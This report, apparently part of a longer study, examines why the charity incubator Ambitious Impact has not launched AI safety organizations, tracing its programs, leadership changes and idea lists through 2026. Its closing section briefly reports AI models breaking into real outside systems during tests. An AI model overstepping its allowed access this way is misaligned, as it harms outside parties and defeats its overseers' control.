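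Several other incubators work in the field in 2026. Catalyze Impact and an incubator at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, both help people start AI safety organizations, even if they do not yet have an idea. One of Catalyze Impact's supporters had mentioned it as a new organization at the end of the 2023 thread. The Seldon Accelerator supports startups, and Entrepreneur First has a program for defensive technology. Savoie's point that others were doing this work is therefore stronger now than when he made it. At that time, one of his four examples had already closed and another was about to change course.

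### The dispute over Founding to Give

In 2024 AIM launched Founding to Give, a program for people who start ordinary companies and pledge to give effective charities half of what they make from selling them. In *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator*, Yanni objected that AIM had entered the very crowded field of startups before trying to help AI safety. Yanni also suspected that insiders knew why AI safety organizations were hard to start but kept the reasons private, perhaps to avoid shaming people who had failed.

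Most of the replies defended AIM. One commenter quoted Savoie's 0% and asked why AIM would build a program around a cause that none of its staff put first. Another, who had dealt with former AIM staff, thought the simplest explanation was that AIM did not rate the cause highly. A third noted that AIM's donors and staff had signed up for its near-term focus.

Other commenters questioned whether AI safety needed an incubator. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had raised over $20 million from effective altruist donors in about its first two years, so money for new organizations did not look especially scarce. One commenter had heard that technical research was short of experienced managers, in which case a new organization would mostly compete with existing ones for the same managers.

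Yanni answered that the main complaint was about secrecy, not AIM's choice of cause. That complaint had some basis. Kagan and Snodin had both published frank accounts, but they also offered more detailed versions privately to people who asked.

A year earlier, Savoie had said that new charities could usually find their first grant but struggled to raise the roughly $2 million they needed in years two to five, and that entrepreneurs who had pledged to donate could help fill the gap. Founding to Give was therefore meant partly to raise money for the kind of charity AIM already started. But AIM had been willing to enter a business it did not know well. Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole reason it turned down AI, and its scepticism about the cause probably mattered more.

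AIM ended the program in June 2026. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas and T.K., 2026) reported that two cohorts had drawn over 3,000 applications and produced 38 founders and 24 startups. Founders said that without the program they would have given away about 10% of the proceeds from a sale, instead of 50%. Baas put the direct cost at about £260,000 per cohort, so a single successful company might pay for the whole program. AIM still ended it because the best versions would have needed talent and connections outside its "current comparative advantages", and because it wanted to concentrate on nonprofits. These reasons would apply at least as well to an AI program, though they were not about AI.

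### Training for Good

During the 2024 argument, one commenter claimed that every AIM charity had worked on global development or animal welfare. Another replied that AIM had incubated Training for Good, which by then ran two AI-related fellowships.

AIM had not planned this. In 2021 it recommended three ideas for organizations that would serve the effective altruism movement. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Top EA Meta Charity Ideas for the 2021 Incubation Program* describes one of them as a charity that would find out which skills the movement lacked and teach them in short courses, changing subjects as needs changed. Three founders took up the idea as Training for Good, with a seed grant of $175,000. Their launch announcement included plans for courses on salary negotiation, civil service careers and grantmaking, and for a retreat to introduce executives to effective altruism, but nothing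 about AI.

The turn towards AI began in March 2022, when Training for Good published *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*. The fellowship offered graduates a route into European policy work on new technologies, "especially AI and cybersecurity", and its first round placed seven fellows in think tanks. By the end of the year, the charity had dropped six of its roughly seven programs and built its plans around the EU fellowship and the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists.

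Training for Good's reasons for the change resembled AIM's own reasoning. Its policy fellowship had done much better than its other programs, and the team could tell within about six months whether a fellowship was working by whether fellows got jobs. It also argued that running a fellowship did not require expertise in the career itself, only the ability to spot good candidates and arrange placements. The fellowship is an exception to Snodin's finding that AI projects rarely offer quick feedback and need founders who know the field.

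The charity's belief that AI could threaten humanity's existence probably mattered too, as did money. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* records two grants totalling $461,069, more than twice AIM's seed grant, and classes them as work on the risks of advanced AI. The Tarbell Fellowship initially also covered global poverty and animal welfare, but by its 2024 round it was for journalists who wanted to report on AI.

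In 2023, the year Savoie said AIM did not expect to work on AI, Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* page publicly listed 13 fellows placed in European think tanks and three journalists placed at *TIME*. According to the page, some past fellows were advising members of the European Parliament and key institutions on the EU's AI Act.

The case shows that founders from AIM's program can build a working organization in AI governance, at least when the work is selecting and placing people rather than designing policy. It is much weaker evidence that AIM's research could find good AI ideas, because AIM recommended a general training charity and the AI focus came later. A placement also does not show that policy improved, or that the fellow would not have found similar work anyway. The charity said in 2023 that it had little reliable data on how much difference it had made to people's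 careers.

Training for Good has since split into Talos Network, which runs the policy fellowship, and Tarbell, which supports journalism and publishes Transformer, a publication about AI. *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* (Conrad) put each organization's 2024 budget at more than $1.5 million. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained to NBC News about a story by a Tarbell fellow because a group mentioned in the story helps fund Tarbell.

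Talos Network has 130 alumni, and says over 70% of its fellows have moved into jobs that directly shape AI safety policy. Some have founded organizations, including the French AI safety centre CeSIA. Talos is now testing an incubator for European AI governance organizations, because it thinks the field has too few of them, and plans a full cohort for February 2027. It has worked in the field since 2022, so it has the kind of experience that Kagan and Habryka wanted incubators to have, and that AIM's staff lacked in AI.

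## 2025 and 2026: new leadership, new programs and the place of AI in them

Savoie gave AIM's 2023 answer on AI as its chief executive, so a change of chief executive was a natural time for the answer to change. Samantha Kagel succeeded him on December 1, 2025. The board had considered over 100 people, including outsiders and founders of AIM's charities, and chose an internal candidate who had led the incubation program for a year and a half as chief programs officer. Kagel had earlier worked at Google and as a consultant to nonprofits. The board and Savoie wrote in Ambitious Impact's *Announcing the new AIM CEO!* (2025) that AIM's "mission, values, and spirit remain constant", and did not mention AI. The co-founders, Savoie and Sarek, sit on the board of trustees, according to Ambitious Impact's team page.

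### What the new leaders have said about AI

In a 2026 EA Forum comment, AIM's chief operating officer, Aidan Alexander, addressed readers who think that nearly everyone should be working on AI. Some people had told AIM that it would switch to incubating AI safety organizations if it took AI seriously. Alexander disagreed: "Incubating AI safety organizations isn't our comparative advantage". He said AIM had "close to zero institutional knowledge" of AI safety, including how to research it and how a new organization should navigate the field. He added that AIM would have to relearn, for AI safety, everything it had learned about incubating its usual charities.

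Alexander used "we" and described the executive team's plans, so he was evidently speaking for AIM, though in a comment rather than a formal policy.

Alexander's answer is the same as Savoie's, but with a different emphasis. Savoie had mentioned epistemic scepticism, whereas Alexander did not say that the risks of AI are unknowable or exaggerated. The new leaders may take AI more seriously than Savoie did, or Alexander may have picked an argument that his readers could accept without changing their minds about AI. The comment fits either explanation, so it isn't good evidence that the scepticism has faded.

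AIM could fix some of its ignorance through research. It knew little about biosecurity before 2022 and spent a research round learning about it. In his September 2025 question session, Savoie listed "domain experience" among the things he had overvalued early on, and said that the choice of co-founders predicts a charity's success far better than the choice of idea. He estimated that about a third of AIM's charities become leaders in their field, compared with about a tenth of those started by others in the movement, though he thought part of the gap came from AIM's reputation with funders. If AIM's main skill is choosing and pairing founders, some of that skill should carry over to AI. Alexander's point about tradeoffs is harder to answer, because every AI charity would take staff time away from charities that AIM already knows how to start.

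Alexander proposed that AIM help other incubators instead. AIM would publish what it has learned, advise new incubators and let their founders watch its program from the inside, as the founder of a South American incubator was already doing. His example from AI safety was Catalyze Impact, which is staffed by AIM alumni and works out of AIM's London office. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot program in the winter of 2024/25 with 11 young organizations and accepted founders of companies and nonprofits. Alexander said AIM was starting to work closely with it. His one condition for partnerships was that they not pull AIM away from launching charities.

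This is the main change since 2023, when Savoie simply pointed to the other incubators. AIM now plans to spend some of its executives' time on AI safety, indirectly. It is too early to know how much this will achieve. The essay *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that grantmakers have held back the growth of young AI safety groups, sometimes deliberately. If that is right, better advice from AIM would solve only part of the problem.

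Kagel herself has said less. When Coefficient Giving asked her in July 2026 which cause areas she was most excited to explore, she named health systems, economic growth, mental health and family planning. She also wanted ideas that help in two fields at once, such as climate and health, or that can reach a whole country. She did not mention AI, but the interviewer did not ask about it. In its introduction to the interview, Coefficient Giving wrote that AIM's program is interested in any cost-effective way to help people or animals, "regardless of cause area", which is hard to reconcile with Alexander's comment.

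The research team has shown some interest in AI, but not in governing it. On June 4, Fairless, Murar and Cox (2026) announced in *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)* that AIM would look for new ideas on livelihoods and economic growth in poorer countries. They were "especially excited" about five topics, including "artificial intelligence for development", which they didn't define. It most likely means using AI to make poorer countries richer. Since they wanted ideas that could influence national growth agendas, it might also include advising governments on how to adopt AI, which is technology policy but has little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe.

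In an October 2025 job advertisement, Ambitious Impact said it launched about 10 nonprofits a year and aimed to launch 20 in 2026. It called finding the best people and ideas its biggest bottleneck. It has research managers for animals, health and development, and health and wellbeing.

### The charity ideas AIM published

The table covers the idea lists that AIM published from early 2025 to August 2026, as AIM itself headlined or summarized them.

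| List | What AIM offered |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Lead batteries, "differential learning" and livelihoods |
| February 2026 cohort | Air-quality monitoring, cleaner brick kilns, finance for small farmers, a mobile-phone program on water and hygiene, and lobbying for alternative proteins |
| Philanthropy round, planned for mid-2026 | Examples only: advice for donors, training for grantmakers, networks of funders, specialized funds |
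| September 2026 cohort | Four ideas, from mobile contraceptive clinics to digital mental health care, and later three more |
| Specialist track, September 2026 | Better foreign aid and less salt in food |
| Animal round, February 2027 | Problems in farming technology, welfare research, recruitment, neglected species and breeding |

No AI governance idea appears in these headlines and summaries, or in the titles of the 20 posts the EA Forum lists for AIM between August 2025 and August 2026. AIM's researchers may still have considered one and dropped it early.

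AIM has made slightly more progress with AI as a tool. The water and hygiene program in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Introducing our newest recommended ideas* and the mental health idea for September 2026 are both digital, but AIM does not say in its summaries that either uses AI. For the animal round, Charity Entrepreneurship invited machine-learning engineers to apply and counted experience with computer vision as a plus, because it wants founders who can build technology for farms. Founders might therefore use AI, but AIM has not recommended a particular AI product. "Artificial intelligence for development" is at an even earlier stage. It is a topic to explore, and AIM does not plan to incubate charities on livelihoods and growth until the second half of 2027.

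No idea on the lists is a response to AI's effects on another cause, but AI did affect one of AIM's existing programs, Founding to Give. When Baas and T.K. explained in June 2026 why AIM was ending it, they wrote that AI had drastically changed how people build and value software, which made the returns from startups even more uncertain. They now thought that starting a company to donate the proceeds was promising only for well-suited founders working "on the frontiers of AI", and they left it to somebody else to build a program for such founders.

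AIM's criteria for ideas had changed little by early 2026. Ambitious Impact's *Introducing our newest charity recommendations* states that the four ideas for September had tractability in common, since each had a well-evidenced problem and a clear path to implementation. It would be hard for an AI governance idea to meet the first condition. AIM then added three more ideas in *CEIP Sept 2026* (2026), which explains that founders pass over some good ideas in every round and gives hypertension as an example of a problem that gets too little attention.

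### Philanthropy, specialists and animals

AIM announced three incubation rounds for 2026, one more than usual, and devoted the extra one to philanthropy. Savoie guessed that AIM would find about six ideas that each justified a new charity, perhaps three of them aimed at very rich donors. Applicants could also propose their own ideas, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's page on the round. A new fund or donor network could in principle have supported AI governance, but AIM did not specify a cause in its examples.

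The choice is relevant to AI governance because a philanthropy charity also does good only through a long chain of other people's decisions. It has to persuade a donor, the donor has to choose a better charity, and that charity has to succeed. But a philanthropy charity can count the money it moves within a year or so, and AIM already knew the field. Before AIM, Savoie had co-founded an organization that raised money for effective charities.

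With the specialist founder track, AIM relaxes its older rule of recruiting generalists and letting them find an idea during the program. Specialists apply to build either the foreign aid charity or the salt charity, so they know their idea from the first day. For the salt charity, AIM wanted someone with a background in public health policy. It expected to pair each specialist with a generalist but was open to other arrangements.

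AIM also accepted slower feedback. It told applicants for the aid charity to expect "long feedback loops" and "genuine uncertainty about outcomes", and told applicants for the salt charity that they would measure progress in years. Nearly the same warnings would apply to an AI governance charity. But AIM had a cost-effectiveness estimate for each idea. It calculated that even one early policy win on foreign aid could avert a DALY for $60 to $314, and it had found at least 10 promising countries. Such an estimate would be much harder to make for AI governance.

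The animal round changes the other end of the model, the finished idea. AIM will mostly offer "frontier problems" instead, along with some finished plans. The steps are:

1. AIM's researchers assess more than 100 problems and shortlist a few.
2. Founders train for about two months, from February 1 to April 5, 2027, and leave with a co-founder and a plan for exploring a problem.
3. They spend three months meeting people in the industry and testing possible approaches. AIM continues their stipends and pays for costs such as flights and contractors.
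4. They ask for seed funding in July. Founders who already know what they want to build can ask earlier.

AI governance would benefit from an exploration phase, because a founder could spend it learning what regulators need. The phase would also partly address Snodin's complaint that AI is difficult for generalists, though three months is too short to build the relationships that AIM expects of its aid specialists.

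AIM still has to choose the problems, and its criteria would be hard for AI governance to meet. AIM said in its August 2026 announcement that it would assess each problem's scale, its economics, the strength of the evidence, the other parties involved and whether several plausible solutions are already visible. AI governance would do well on scale and has plausible solutions, such as reporting rules and independent audits, but it would do worse on evidence. AIM's assessment of the other parties includes whether opposition can be overcome and whether governments enforce the rules, and the answers for AI vary by country.

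The practical case against incubating AI governance organizations is weaker than it was in 2023, because AIM can no longer say that it works only with generalists, quick results and finished ideas. But it has made these exceptions only in fields it already knew. For the animal round, it is rebuilding its research, recruitment, curriculum and mentoring around one cause, and it has brought in Aaron Boddy, who co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project through AIM in 2021. It would have to do the same for AI with almost no experience in the field. AIM would first have to want an AI program, but it could then probably hire people with that experience, since its alumni already work at Catalyze Impact.

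AIM's plans give no sign that it does. *Why now might be the best time ever* (Alexander and Boddy, 2026) promises a particularly large global health cohort for the second half of 2027 and more global health charities than ever in 2028.

### Money from the AI industry

Alexander and Boddy argued that animal charities could grow faster because donors had more money to give. The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which Sarek chairs, had received more in six months than in the previous six years. When a reader asked why, Alexander replied on May 29, 2026 that he did not "have much visibility into this", but suggested that some foundations had decided to spend faster, that the fund had put more work into attracting donors, and that some people who earn money in order to donate it had grown rich from shares in AI labs and related investments.

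AIM therefore links some of the new money to the AI industry, but cautiously and as only one of several causes. *The AI Windfall*, an August 2026 essay in a farm animal welfare newsletter, is much more direct. It reports that newly rich AI workers and investors had already given tens of millions of dollars to help farmed animals that year, and recommends AIM's animal round as a way to create projects for such donors to fund. If this is right, the AI boom has already influenced which charities AIM starts by making animal welfare easier to fund.

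The animal round also includes two optional weeks in San Francisco. AIM says the trip is meant to let founders test early ideas on leading thinkers in the animal movement and to encourage founders to think bigger. The dates overlap with an effective altruism conference and the Sentient Futures Summit, which deals partly with AI's effects on animals. AIM says the movement's biggest funders will be there too. Some of them may have made their money in AI, but AIM does not mention AI companies or give AI as a reason for the trip.

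### The 2023 reasons under 2026 conditions

Conditions outside AIM have changed more than its position has. California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. A governance charity can now find out within a year or two whether a bill passed and whether companies are following it, which weakens the objection that feedback is slow. Small groups can also take part. Fortune reported in October 2025 that a three-person nonprofit had worked on the California law, although the nonprofit also accused OpenAI of trying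 to intimidate it. This evidence does less to answer Savoie's epistemic scepticism. The incidents show that AI systems can cause real, unintended harm, but not how likely a catastrophe is or how much a reporting rule reduces the danger. The new laws also do not give AIM any expertise in AI or change what its staff care about most, and other incubators are still doing this work.
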